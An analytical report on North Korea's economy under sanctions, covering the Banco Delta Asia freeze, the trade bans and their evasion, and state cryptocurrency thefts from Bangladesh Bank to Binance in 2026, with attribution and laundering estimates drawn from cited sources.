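North Korea responded by boycotting the Six-Party Talks, the negotiations on its nuclear programme with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. It stayed away for 13 months, demanding that Washington lift the restrictions, and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

North Korea had already produced the plutonium for its 2006 test before the Treasury acted in late 2005, so the freeze had little chance of preventing the test. The test therefore does not show that the freeze did not hurt North Korea. Trade with China gives a better reason to doubt the freeze's economic reach. It grew from about $1.6 billion in 2005 to $1.7 billion in 2006 and nearly $2 billion in 2007, so North Korea evidently still had ways to pay.

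The freeze worked better as bargaining pressure. North Korea returned to the talks in December 2006 and agreed in February 2007 to shut the Yongbyon reactor. American officials met separately with the North Koreans about the bank, and these meetings are thought to have contributed to the agreement, according to NCNK. The fuel oil that the other countries promised presumably contributed too.

Returning the money then took more than three months. On 19 March 2007 the Treasury's Daniel Glaser announced that the roughly $25 million would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing, for humanitarian and educational purposes (*Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds*). But the Treasury had finalised its rule against Banco Delta Asia five days earlier, and no other bank would accept money directly from it. The United States said North Korea could withdraw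 the cash. Most analysts at the time thought North Korea insisted on a bank transfer because it wanted to re-enter the international financial system.

In the end, the two governments sent the money through central banks. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Transmittal of USG Assurances Regarding Banco Delta Asia* (2007) reproduces the diplomatic note in which Washington promised not to take legal action against the Russian banks and officials who helped, and to compensate them for any costs of a legal challenge. About $23 million went from Macau's monetary authority to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then to Russia's central bank, and then to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East where North Korea had an account. North Korea confirmed on 25 June that the dispute was over and shut the reactor in July.

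In 2007 testimony reproduced by Iran Watch, David Asher, a former American official, called the action "extremely effective" against North Korea's weapons and smuggling networks, though he objected to the return of the money. There is good evidence that North Korea badly wanted its banking access back, but much less public evidence about the effect on the weapons networks, because outsiders don't know what they tried and failed to buy. The shutdown also left North Korea free to pursue uranium enrichment, which it revealed in 2010.

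The difficulty of returning the money also showed why this kind of pressure is hard to use in bargaining. The target must believe that relief will follow a concession, but banks had left out of fear, and the American government could not order them back. The Treasury did not lift its measure against Banco Delta Asia until August 2020, after a legal settlement (NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*).

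### What the bans did to trade

The table combines trade figures from the Korea Trade-Investment Promotion Agency (KOTRA), a South Korean state body, with growth estimates from the Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank. The Korea Times (2021) and The Korea Times (2026) report several of the trade figures.

| Year | Exports ($ million) | Imports ($ million) | Economic growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
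| 2016 | 2,820 | 3,730 | 3.9% |
| 2017 | 1,770 | 3,780 | −3.5% |
| 2018 | 243 | 2,600 | −4.1% |
| 2019 | 278 | 2,960 | 0.4% |
| 2020 | 89 | 774 | −4.5% |
| 2025 | 469 | 2,660 | 3.5% |

North Korea's exports fell by 91% between 2016 and 2018, while its imports fell by 30%. Almost all of this trade was with China. Exports to China dropped 86% in 2018, according to Asiapress (2020), and total trade with China was down 57.4% in the first three quarters of that year (AsiaNews, 2020).

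In January 2020 North Korea closed its border to keep out Covid-19. Imports fell by 74% in a year, far more than the sanctions had ever reduced them, and trade with China shrank to $539 million, according to Chinese customs data reported by Rappler. The closure reduced imports, including food and medicine that the resolutions allowed, while the sanctions had mainly reduced exports. Estimates of the sanctions' effect should therefore stop at the end of 2019. By 2025 trade with China had returned to $2.73 billion, close to the $2.79 billion of 2019 (StratNews Global), even though the bans remained in force.

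The Bank of Korea's estimates show two bad years after the bans and then a pause. Growth resumed in 2023 and has exceeded 3% a year since, which the bank attributes partly to cooperation with Russia (The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026)). These estimates are rough because North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. The bank relies instead on intelligence, trade agencies and South Korean ministries, and some specialists find its estimates too optimistic (Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*).

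In 2018 North Korea recorded $2.6 billion of imports and $243 million of exports, a deficit of almost $2.4 billion. It must have covered this from savings, the wages of workers abroad, smuggling, theft, or Chinese credit and aid. Outsiders don't know the mix, but the deficit was nearly four times ICAN's estimate of North Korea's nuclear spending in 2019.

### Night lights and market prices

National figures can't separate the effects of the sanctions from those of bad harvests or a change of economic plan. *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tried to isolate the sanctions' effects by comparing 174 North Korean counties, some of which depended much more than others on banned exports.

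The researchers identified each county's industries from a list of 2,960 companies mentioned in two state newspapers, giving more weight to companies mentioned more often. They combined this with pre-sanctions trade data to calculate how much of each county's industry the export bans hit. They estimated output from satellite measurements of light at about 1:30 a.m., when street lights outside Pyongyang are mostly off and some factories are running a night shift.

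Between 2013 and 2019, lights dimmed more in counties more exposed to the export bans. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure had 34 percentage points more of its industry under the bans than one at the 25th percentile. Each additional point was associated with a 0.288% fall in light, and data from similar Chinese counties suggested that a 1% fall in light corresponded to a 0.419% fall in output. The more exposed county therefore lost about 34 × 0.288 × 0.419 = 4.1% more of its manufacturing output. More and less exposed counties had followed similar trends before the sanctions, which makes it more likely that the bans caused the difference. The evidence on banned imports of materials and machinery is weaker, because the result depends on the starting year.

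Kim and colleagues then built a model of trade between the counties, and used it to estimate that the sanctions reduced national manufacturing output by 12.9% and real income by 15.3%. The income figure covers only labour income and prices in manufacturing, not losses across the whole economy. The model also predicts individual counties poorly. Where it predicted that one county would do 10% worse than another, the lights implied a difference of only about 2%. Errors in the data could explain some of this gap, but the national totals are much less certain than the finding that exposed counties suffered more.

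Moon's *Dark North Korea* reports that a South Korean researcher, Kim Daul, also found that night lights fell, by about 5.4% a year from 2017, except in some areas with active trade. However, *Measurement errors in popular night lights data may bias estimated impacts* (Kim, Gibson and Boe-Gibson, 2024) warns that widely used light data blur the borders between places and miss the dimmest places, which matters in a country as dark as North Korea. The 174-county study used a newer satellite instrument that reduces the blurring.

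Market prices suggest that import bans hurt people in other cities more than the elite in Pyongyang. Kim and colleagues compared the prices of about 70 products in six cities in the two years before and after each product came under sanctions. Prices of products under import bans rose by about 38% relative to the others. The increase appeared in the other five cities but not in Pyongyang. The result rests on only eight such products, but it fits an earlier finding by the economist Yong Suk Lee, in *International Isolation and Regional Inequality*, that the capital, manufacturing cities and trade hubs near China became relatively brighter at night when sanctions increased.

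Two other prices, the exchange rate and the price of food, hardly moved. Traders paid roughly 8,000 won for a dollar before and after the bans, according to Daily NK, a news site with contacts inside the country. A country that loses nine-tenths of its exports would normally see its currency fall. North Korea may have spent its reserves, earned dollars that do not appear in trade statistics, or restricted imports so that fewer people needed dollars. The stable food prices have a simpler explanation, since 38 North's *China-North Korea Trade* (2020) reports that Chinese food exports to North Korea hit a record in 2019.

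Recorded trade also understates what crossed the border. Chinese customs reported no textile imports from North Korea after 2017, yet North Korea kept buying Chinese fabric. 38 North infers from these purchases that the export garment industry had not collapsed.

### Agents, front companies and ships

State trading companies handle North Korea's foreign trade. Most are attached to a ministry, a party office or the army, and many keep staff in China. John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called this network "North Korea, Inc." and studied it partly by interviewing defectors who had managed such companies. They presented the work in November 2016 at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016).

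In the arrangement they describe, a Chinese broker buys goods as if for its own business and passes them on to the North Korean company. The supplier and the banks see only a Chinese customer. A front company, which exists mainly to hide the real buyer or owner, can make the North Korean company even harder to trace. The North Korean company may also keep its earnings in China and spend them there, so that no payment to North Korea passes through a bank.

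Park and Walsh argued that sanctions had improved this system. As dealing with North Korea became riskier, its companies offered higher commissions, which attracted more experienced brokers with better contacts. These brokers could reach suppliers that the North Koreans could not. Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox* (2016) reports Park's observation that the weapons programmes had got better as sanctions increased.

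That correlation between sanctions and progress proves little on its own, because the Council added sanctions whenever North Korea tested something new. Both would have risen together even if sanctions had slowed the work. The point about commissions is stronger. If a broker's fee rises from 5% to 20% of the price of the goods, a budget of $1 million buys about $833,000 worth of parts, down from $952,000. A programme with a small import bill can absorb that loss, especially if the better broker finds parts that the old one could not.

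In September 2016 the US Justice Department charged Dandong Hongxiang, a large trading company in a Chinese border city, with using front companies to make dollar payments for a sanctioned North Korean bank. C4ADS, an American non-profit, had found that Hongxiang's corporate group did more than $500 million of trade with North Korea between 2011 and 2015. Hongxiang is the sort of capable partner that Park and Walsh had in mind. Its case also shows the weakness of relying on such a partner, because a big company has assets to lose and leaves records that investigators can find.

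Bulk goods are harder to hide than missile parts. Ships disguise a cargo's origin by carrying it out of a North Korean port and transferring it to another ship at sea, often with their tracking equipment off. North Korea imports oil the same way. In March 2019 the UN Panel of Experts reported a massive increase in these transfers and concluded that they made the latest sanctions ineffective.

The Panel's later figures suggest that this was overstated. It reported in 2020 that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal, worth about $370 million, between January and August 2019. That value exceeded the country's entire recorded exports for the year, so smuggling clearly mattered. But the annual rate was about 5.5 million tonnes, compared with the 22.5 million tonnes that China alone bought in 2016. On those numbers, the ban kept roughly three-quarters of the coal off the market.

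China's enforcement also weakened. *China North Korea Strategic Rift* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, dates the change to 2018, when Xi Jinping began meeting Kim Jong Un. According to the report, Beijing violated its UN commitments from then on and increased both legal and illegal trade. Recorded trade rose in 2019, most likely because of more sanctions evasion, according to the research site North Korea in the World. Evasion earned North Korea foreign currency that it could spend on legal imports.

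### The request at Hanoi

Kim and President Trump met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019, fourteen months after the last round of sanctions, but reached no deal. Trump said that North Korea had wanted all the sanctions lifted. Its foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, replied that it had asked for relief from only five of the eleven UN resolutions it counted, those adopted in 2016 and 2017, and only from the parts that hurt the civilian economy. In return, it had offered to permanently dismantle the plutonium and uranium facilities at Yongbyon with American experts present.

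The two accounts are more similar than they sound. The measures Ri listed were the trade bans, which accounted for most of the economic pressure, so lifting them would have left mainly the restrictions on weapons goods and a few others. The United States wanted more than Yongbyon in exchange, because North Korea had at least one other enrichment site.

The request is good evidence that the trade bans hurt, because it was prompt and specific and came with a substantial offer. Kim also acknowledged economic trouble at a party congress in January 2021 and blamed "external factors" for the failure of the national economic plan, though by then the border had been closed for a year.

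Kim's request to lift the bans does not show that the weapons programme was short of money. He might have made the same request to speed up economic growth and keep the elite content. When Trump refused, Kim did not improve his offer. In April 2019 he told North Korea's parliament that he would no longer fixate on sanctions relief, and weapons tests resumed the next month.

### Did the sanctions slow the weapons programme?

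The political economists Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland explain in *Hard Target* (2017) why economic pressure on North Korea so rarely changes its policy. The government can protect the people it depends on and let everyone else bear the losses, because citizens can't vote it out or organise against it. Foreign partners also weaken the effect of the pressure. In their earlier paper, *Sanctioning North Korea*, Haggard and Noland found that the nuclear crisis had pushed the country towards China and other partners that had little interest in applying pressure themselves. Their account would predict the stable prices in Pyongyang. The Asan Forum's *Sanctions and Nuclear Weapons are Changing North Korea* goes further, stating that sanctions had "arguably, not even slowed" the nuclear programme.

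Supporters of pressure reply that governments hardly tried it. The Council waited until 2016, ten years after the first nuclear test, to target the main exports, and China's enforcement weakened within about a year of the last ban. The sanctions blog freekorea.us argued in a 2014 reply to Park that the Treasury had beaten skilled money launderers before, including those of al-Qaeda and the Medellín drug cartel, and could do so again if it had enough investigators. It conceded that repeating the success of 2005 would be harder because North Korea had since diversified its sources of income.

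The supporters are right about the timing. By the time the bans took full effect in 2018, North Korea had completed all six of its nuclear tests and launched missiles with intercontinental range, so the bans could only have affected what came later. Their argument shows that stricter sanctions might have worked, but not that the actual ones did.

Showing that sanctions slowed the programme would require evidence of what North Korea would have built without them. Internal records or engineers' testimony about shortages would be best, and missile wreckage could also help. A pause in testing is poor evidence because it can have other causes. North Korea tested no long-range missiles in 2018 or 2019, but Kim had declared the nuclear force complete in November 2017 and was negotiating with Trump.

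There is some evidence that export controls slowed the weapons programme, since the aluminium tubes that authorities intercepted in 2003 must have taken time to replace. No comparable evidence has come to light for the trade bans. At the congress where Kim admitted that the economic plan had failed, he also set out a list of new weapons, including a solid-fuel intercontinental missile and a spy satellite. North Korea tested the missile in April 2023 and put a satellite into orbit that November. If the bans had left the whole state short of money, both plans should have suffered, so Kim seems to have protected the weapons plan at the expense of the economic one.

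The border closure tested the weapons programme more harshly than the sanctions did. Imports fell by three-quarters in 2020 and stayed low in 2021. North Korea launched few missiles in those two years but a record number in 2022, when trade had only partly recovered. Its capacity to make weapons-grade material also grew quickly after 2021. The programme could evidently run on stockpiles and domestic supplies, or on the few shipments that still got in. But Kim's government decided what crossed the border, and it could have let in centrifuge parts while keeping out food and medicine.

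## Thefts from Bangladesh Bank to Bybit: how hacking became state income

North Korea was robbing banks before the Security Council restricted its main exports. In February 2016, a month before the first limits on its coal, hackers tried to take $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. Nine years later, a North Korean group took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, about three times the country's recorded exports for all of 2025. By then the hackers had moved from banks to cryptocurrency, where far fewer people can stop a payment.

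### How a closed country trains hackers

According to Yeung's *How North Korea built the world's best army of hackers* (2026), most North Koreans cannot reach the outside world, and even the few with phones or computers see only a censored national network. The state can still train hackers, because students can learn mathematics and programming offline and it needs only a few thousand skilled people.

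The Jerusalem Post's *Kim Jong Un's secret cyber army* uses the accounts of three defectors to describe how North Korea selects its hackers. The authorities pick 150 to 200 children a year, some as young as 11, to study computer science. At 17 the best go to the leading universities, and after further screening a small number join the military's cyber unit. They study advanced mathematics, foreign languages, and cryptocurrency protocols, and learn to take apart foreign hardware. Others learn to write software for Western firms, which hire them remotely without knowing who they are.

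Successful hackers can get a large flat in Pyongyang, party membership and trips to China, where the internet is freer. Their unit may keep up to 30% of what it steals, in dollars. The 30% figure comes from Kim Heung-kwang, who trained hackers but fled in 2004, five years before bitcoin appeared, so his knowledge of recent rewards is probably second-hand. The flats and party membership cost the state no foreign currency.

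There is independent evidence that the teaching is good. In 2019 a team from Kim Chaek University of Technology in Pyongyang came eighth in the world finals of the main university programming contest.

South Korea's intelligence service estimated in 2024 that about 8,400 people worked in North Korean cyberwarfare. At 200 children a year, filling that many posts would take 42 years, even if every child became a hacker. Most of the staff must therefore have been recruited in other ways or do supporting work.

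North Korea's most capable hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency, which the UN sanctioned in 2016. The MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) counts at least seven hacking groups in one of the bureau's departments. Four of these, which newspapers often lump together as the Lazarus Group, belong to a unit called the 110 Research Institute and devote much of their effort to earning money. Some hackers work abroad under the names of front companies.

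### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

Like the Hanoi bank in the earlier example, Bangladesh's central bank kept dollars in New York, in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank. The hackers got into the central bank's computers and obtained what they needed to send payment orders over SWIFT in its name, so they did not have to break into SWIFT or the Federal Reserve. On the evening of 4 February, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, they sent 35 orders that looked genuine.

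The New York Fed blocked 30 of the orders, worth about $850 million, largely by luck. The hackers had chosen a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and "Jupiter" was also in the name of a shipping company under American sanctions against Iran. The screening software flagged the word, and staff examined the orders more closely. Another order sent $20 million to a supposed charity in Sri Lanka, but the hackers had misspelled "foundation". A bank along the route queried the spelling, and the money came back.

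The remaining four orders sent $81 million to accounts in Manila opened under false names. A request to stop the payments arrived on a public holiday, and the bank branch released most of the money. Much of it went into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover. One casino agent returned about $15 million, but nearly a decade after the theft Bangladesh was still trying to recover the rest through the courts.

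The thieves and their helpers therefore kept about $66 million, or 7% of what they had tried to take. How much of this reached North Korea is unknown. American prosecutors later alleged that North Korean hackers had tried to steal more than $1.2 billion from banks in several countries between 2015 and 2019, but no other bank theft is known to have yielded nearly as much.

### The Ronin bridge, 2022

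According to the MSMT, the Reconnaissance General Bureau formed a team in 2016 or 2017 to steal cryptocurrency, after its first successes against banks. The MSMT attributes the change to a worsening economy, tighter sanctions, and a fast-growing cryptocurrency industry with weak security. Sanctions can only be part of the explanation, because the bureau set up the team before the trade bans took full effect in 2018. The price of bitcoin also rose more than tenfold during 2017, which would have attracted thieves from any country.

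The largest theft of the next few years was from a bridge, a service that lets people use tokens from one blockchain on another. A bridge holds the original tokens and issues matching ones on the second chain, so a popular one builds up a large pool. The bridge, Ronin, served an online game, Axie Infinity, made by the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis. Withdrawals needed approval from five of nine keys, which were supposed to belong to separate parties. Sky Mavis held four of them and could still use a fifth because nobody had cancelled a temporary permission from the previous year. The hackers reportedly got into the company through a fake job offer to one of its engineers.

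On 23 March 2022 the hackers took 173,600 ether, the token of the Ethereum blockchain, and 25.5 million units of a stablecoin pegged to the dollar. Nobody noticed for six days, until a customer could not make a withdrawal. The stolen funds were worth about $540 million on the day of the theft and more than $600 million by the time Sky Mavis announced it, because the price of ether had risen.

Investigators recovered a small part of the stolen tokens. In September 2022 Chainalysis, an American blockchain analysis company, announced that investigators had seized more than $30 million, or about 10% of the total after allowing for a fall in prices. Norwegian police seized about $6 million more early in 2023. Part of the proceeds was held in Cambodian accounts controlled by a representative of Green Pine, a North Korean arms dealer under UN sanctions, according to the MSMT.

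### Bybit, 2025

Bybit, based in Dubai, was by some estimates the second-largest crypto exchange in the world. It kept much of its customers' ether in a "cold" wallet, whose keys are normally offline, and several people had to approve each transfer. The software for approving transfers came from an outside supplier, and the thieves compromised the laptop of one of the supplier's developers, according to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026). On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually handed over control of the wallet.

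Requiring several approvals protects against one careless or dishonest employee, but it did not help here because every approver saw the same false information. The FBI blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, one of the four groups in the 110 Research Institute. The MSMT finds that TraderTraitor also went through suppliers to rob the exchanges DMM Bitcoin in Japan and WazirX in India in 2024. It attributes about $2.58 billion of thefts between January 2024 and September 2025 to the group, 91% of the total it counted for North Korea.

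Bybit's customers withdrew more than $4 billion within about a day, but the exchange borrowed enough to pay them and stayed open, whereas DMM Bitcoin closed. Bybit offered rewards for help recovering the money, and in April 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said companies had frozen 3.84% of it, or about $56 million. Investigators could still trace another 69% but had lost track of the rest. Tracing tokens doesn't recover them, because whoever has the keys can still move them.

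### Why cryptocurrency suited a sanctioned state

The hackers deceived both Bangladesh Bank's systems and Bybit's staff. In 2016 the Bangladesh Bank payment orders still had to pass through the New York Fed, the banks along the route and a branch in Manila. Any of them could hold a payment and ask questions, and two of them stopped 91% of the money. The Bybit transfer had no intermediaries, so the thieves had all $1.46 billion once the blockchain recorded it. Financial sanctions also rely on intermediaries, and in this case the United States had no bank to threaten.

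Transfers are also final, with a few exceptions. A stablecoin's issuer can freeze its tokens, and an exchange can freeze any stolen tokens deposited with it. In 2016, Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite their records to undo a large theft. Some people suggested doing so again after the Bybit theft, but developers replied that this would disrupt far too many unrelated transactions.

Pooling money is not unique to cryptocurrency, since a central bank's dollar account also holds a great deal, but the pool was now held by a different kind of institution. A single wallet at Bybit, a company less than seven years old, contained about one and a half times what the hackers had tried to take from Bangladesh's foreign reserves.

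One disadvantage of cryptocurrency for a thief is that anyone can watch stolen tokens move on a blockchain. The Manila casinos, by contrast, kept poor records, and investigators soon lost track of the money.

### Turning tokens into money

The MSMT describes the usual laundering process in nine steps, which fall into three stages. The thieves first convert what they stole into tokens that no issuer can freeze, mainly ether and bitcoin. They then move these tokens between blockchains and through mixers, sometimes more than once, and may store them for a while. Near the end, they exchange the tokens for a dollar stablecoin, which brokers prefer, and sell it for ordinary money. They hold the stablecoin only briefly because its issuer can freeze it.

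Most of the brokers are in China. They take the tokens, keep a cut, and pay yuan from separate funds into Chinese bank accounts or cards that North Koreans control, often under other people's names. No money crosses a border, so correspondent banks have no transfer to screen. North Korean trading companies had long kept their export earnings in China in much the same way, and the hackers could use similar contacts.

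The MSMT says North Koreans have used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and IT work. Its members say they have given Beijing the names, photographs and account numbers of several brokers since 2023, and that China has not indicated that it acted on them. In 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with laundering more than $100 million, most of it from a theft of about $250 million from an exchange in 2018.

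North Korea has also laundered stolen money through Cambodia. In May 2025 the US Treasury proposed cutting off the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, under Section 311, the law it had used against Banco Delta Asia. It finished the rule in five months, compared with eighteen for Banco Delta Asia. The Treasury had traced at least $37.6 million from North Korean thefts to Huione's payments business. Chainalysis has estimated that Huione handled more than $49 billion in cryptocurrency from 2021, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*. The traced North Korean money is less than 0.1% of that. Launderers like Huione can earn enough from other criminals that they do not depend on North Korea for business.

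After large North Korean thefts between 2022 and 2025, the stolen funds typically moved in three waves over about 45 days, according to a Chainalysis analysis republished by Asia Times. In the first five days, the launderers distanced the funds from the theft, mostly through mixers and automated trading services. The funds began to reach exchanges in the second week, and from about day 20 they went to services that turn tokens into cash. Chainalysis warns that some funds sit untouched for months or years, and that private sales to brokers may not be visible on a blockchain. The 45 days therefore measure the movement of tokens, and the state may wait longer for the cash.

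After the Bybit theft, the hackers converted more than four-fifths of the ether to bitcoin within two weeks, but cashing out took months. The MSMT identifies a Hong Kong broker who had handled more than $100 million by April and a Russian broker who helped cash out at least $60 million, some of it from Bybit. Together these sums are at most 11% of the haul. The MSMT says in one place that North Korea had cashed out all of the Bybit money by September 2025, and in another that it had "likely" done so. "All" cannot be quite right if companies had frozen nearly 4%, but it is plausible that the thieves turned well over a billion dollars into cash in about seven months.

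In 2024, North Korean IT workers inside Munchables, a cryptocurrency game, stole about $62 million but gave it back. They had not planned how to move the money. One way off the game's blockchain imposed a 14-day wait, and others would take only tiny amounts at a time. The MSMT thinks their poor preparation for laundering was probably one reason they returned it.

The cost of laundering is harder to establish than the time it takes. The MSMT lists fees, operating costs, price changes and seizures as sources of loss, but gives no rate for any of them. Any ether the thieves had not sold by mid-June 2022 had lost about two-thirds of its value since the Ronin theft. Thieves can also gain from price changes, as anyone who held bitcoin from March to September 2025 did.

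Assumed rates allow a rough estimate of the spendable proceeds, meaning what is left after freezes, seizures, fees and price losses. Suppose companies froze 4% of the Bybit haul and prices did not change.

- If brokers and fees took 20% of the rest: $1.46 billion × 0.96 × 0.8 = $1.12 billion
- If they took 50%: $1.46 billion × 0.96 × 0.5 = $0.70 billion

Even the lower figure exceeds ICAN's estimate of $620 million for North Korea's nuclear spending in 2019. The brokers' cut would matter a great deal to an ordinary business, but it matters less to North Korea, which did not have to buy the assets it stole.

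North Korea could avoid brokers if its suppliers took tokens. The MSMT reports that officials have tried this since at least 2023. In 2024 a North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel in a stablecoin, and in 2025 a procurement agent planned to buy an armoured vehicle the same way for nearly $1 million. Neither case is evidence of a completed purchase, and a stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze the payment.

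### Yearly totals and how they are counted

The table lists yearly totals from Chainalysis and the MSMT, using Chainalysis's latest revised figure where there is one. The MSMT's 2023 total is inferred from its statement that the 2024 total was about 50% higher.

| Year | Chainalysis ($ million) | MSMT ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 29 | |
| 2018 | 522 | |
| 2019 | 271 | |
| 2020 | 300 | |
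| 2021 | 429 | |
| 2022 | 1,650 | |
| 2023 | 661 | About 790 |
| 2024 | 1,340 | 1,192 |
| 2025 | 2,020 | 1,646 (to September) |

The Chainalysis column adds up to $7.2 billion, but the company's own cumulative total at the end of 2025 was $6.75 billion, presumably because it had lowered some older figures without announcing the changes. It openly lowered its 2023 figure, initially about $1 billion, after deciding that some of the thefts might not have been North Korean. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, another American analysis company, gives a lower total for the nine years in the table. It counts $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026, which leaves $5.4 billion for those nine years.

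For 2024, TRM first estimated about $800 million, against $1.19 billion from the MSMT and $1.34 billion from Chainalysis. The estimates probably differ mostly because each organization requires a different level of certainty before blaming North Korea. The MSMT counts only thefts that its members attribute to North Korea with high certainty, and it says the true total may be higher. A single doubtful case can change a year's total considerably. For example, American prosecutors have accused North Korea of stealing $75 million from a Slovenian company in December 2017, which is more than twice the Chainalysis total for that year.

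Other differences come from how thefts are counted and dated. The MSMT's list for 2024 omits the $62 million Munchables theft, presumably because the thieves returned the money. The Ronin theft is worth up to $80 million more if valued on the day it was announced rather than the day it happened. The MSMT's report stops in September 2025, and the US State Department later said that North Korea stole another $400 million that year, as O'Kane reports in *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). That brings the total to about $2.05 billion, very close to Chainalysis's figure. The London company Elliptic reached a similar figure for 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025*. Chainalysis helped compile the MSMT's list, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

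Investigators attribute thefts by combining blockchain records with other evidence. Soon after the Bybit theft, some of the stolen ether appeared in the same wallet as money stolen a month earlier from another exchange, Phemex, which suggests that the same people controlled both. Off the blockchain, investigators compare malware, servers and the accounts hackers use to contact victims. The American criminal case over Bangladesh Bank relied partly on email accounts and computer code that linked the theft to the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures. TRM cited evidence from both on and off the blockchain when it blamed TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, according to Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026).

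North Korea denies carrying out any of these thefts. Governments and analysis companies rarely publish enough of their evidence for outsiders to check, and the companies sell protection against the threat they are measuring. Analysts may also identify thieves as North Korean partly by how they launder money, which would help explain why North Korean laundering looks distinctive. These problems affect small and medium-sized thefts more than the largest ones, where several governments and competing companies usually reach the same conclusion.

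The largest thefts account for most of the money. Bybit made up 72% of the Chainalysis total for 2025. Without it, North Korea would have stolen about $560 million that year, less than in 2024. Chainalysis counted 74% fewer known attacks in 2025 and suggests that the hackers slow down after a very large theft to concentrate on laundering the money. Theft on this scale can pay for a great deal, but a North Korean planner could not have known in January 2025 whether it would bring in half a billion dollars or two billion that year.

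## The Binance theft of October 2026: how much can be taken back

A planner who guessed again in January 2026 would have been even more wrong. On 29 October hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, which is about three times what North Korea stole in all of 2025. Token issuers and the American authorities have since stopped about $2.9 billion of this. Most of the rest is in tokens that no issuer can freeze. After launderers' fees and a fall in prices, the rest may leave North Korea with $0.9 billion to $2.8 billion to spend.

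### How the hackers got in

Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November, as Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. The hackers' campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance's security team found the malware and replaced the engineer's computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer and others on the developer team.

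In September the hackers approached a software engineer at Binance with a fake job offer. At the second interview they gave the engineer a test assignment whose files contained malware that Binance's security software missed. By 20 October they had begun to spread from the engineer's computer to two others. On 29 October they reached the tools that control Binance's wallets.

Evidence suggests that the Binance hackers, unlike those who attacked Bybit, exploited the systems that sign payments from "hot" wallets, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). Hot wallets stay connected to the internet so that an exchange can pay withdrawals at any hour without a person approving each one. The hackers used credentials stolen from staff to make Binance's service sign the transfers, so they did not have to steal the keys.

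The first transfers, of almost $400 million, alerted Binance, but the hackers took another $1.4 billion in bitcoin while its staff were investigating. In all, they emptied wallets on ten blockchains and took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Binance puts the total at $6.34 billion. It said it lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke the hackers' access.

Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts to break in during 2026. These failures probably used up little besides the hackers' time, and the one successful theft brought in many times what they all cost.

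Binance halted withdrawals, and the news set off a sell-off in cryptocurrencies, according to The Irish Times' *Cryptocurrency exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion heist* (2026). Lee's *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) reports that by 1 November the exchange said it had replaced about 90% of the stolen amount, roughly $5.7 billion, and planned to reopen withdrawals that day. The loss therefore fell mainly on Binance rather than its customers.

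### The case against TraderTraitor

The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, two days after the theft, and named TraderTraitor, the group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. The Secret Service agreed. The FBI published a list of the hackers' addresses and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions from them (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). President Trump was more cautious on 31 October, saying "We don't know if it's North Korea". On 2 November Kim Yo Jong, speaking for the North Korean government, called the accusation "absurd".

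Binance also blames TraderTraitor, but it has an interest in doing so, because losing to a state's best hackers looks better than losing to ordinary criminals. TRM Labs and Elliptic are competitors, so their agreement is stronger evidence. The Justice Department has also gone to court over money it says North Koreans stole. The method fits too, since the thieves who robbed Ronin in 2022 reportedly used a fake job offer.

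### Why issuers could freeze some of the money

A stablecoin's issuer controls the program that records how many tokens each address holds, and can make it reject any transfer from a particular address. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), Tether froze 971.1 million tokens of its stablecoin, USDT, 37 minutes after the hackers' main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million of its own, USDC, three minutes later. Together, the frozen tokens were worth about $1.8 billion.

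Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them on their own blockchains. Ether is easier to stop on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, because a Security Council can intervene there in an emergency. The council set the precedent in April 2026, after hackers stole $292 million from a cryptocurrency service called Kelp DAO. It moved 30,766 of the stolen ether, worth about $71 million, to a frozen wallet without affecting other users, according to BitPinas' *Arbitrum Freezes $70M from KelpDAO Exploit, Intercepting North Korean Hackers*. This also showed Arbitrum's users that a committee could move their own ether. The council intervened again after the Binance theft, and together it and the stablecoin issuers froze nearly $2.7 billion, according to TRM Labs.

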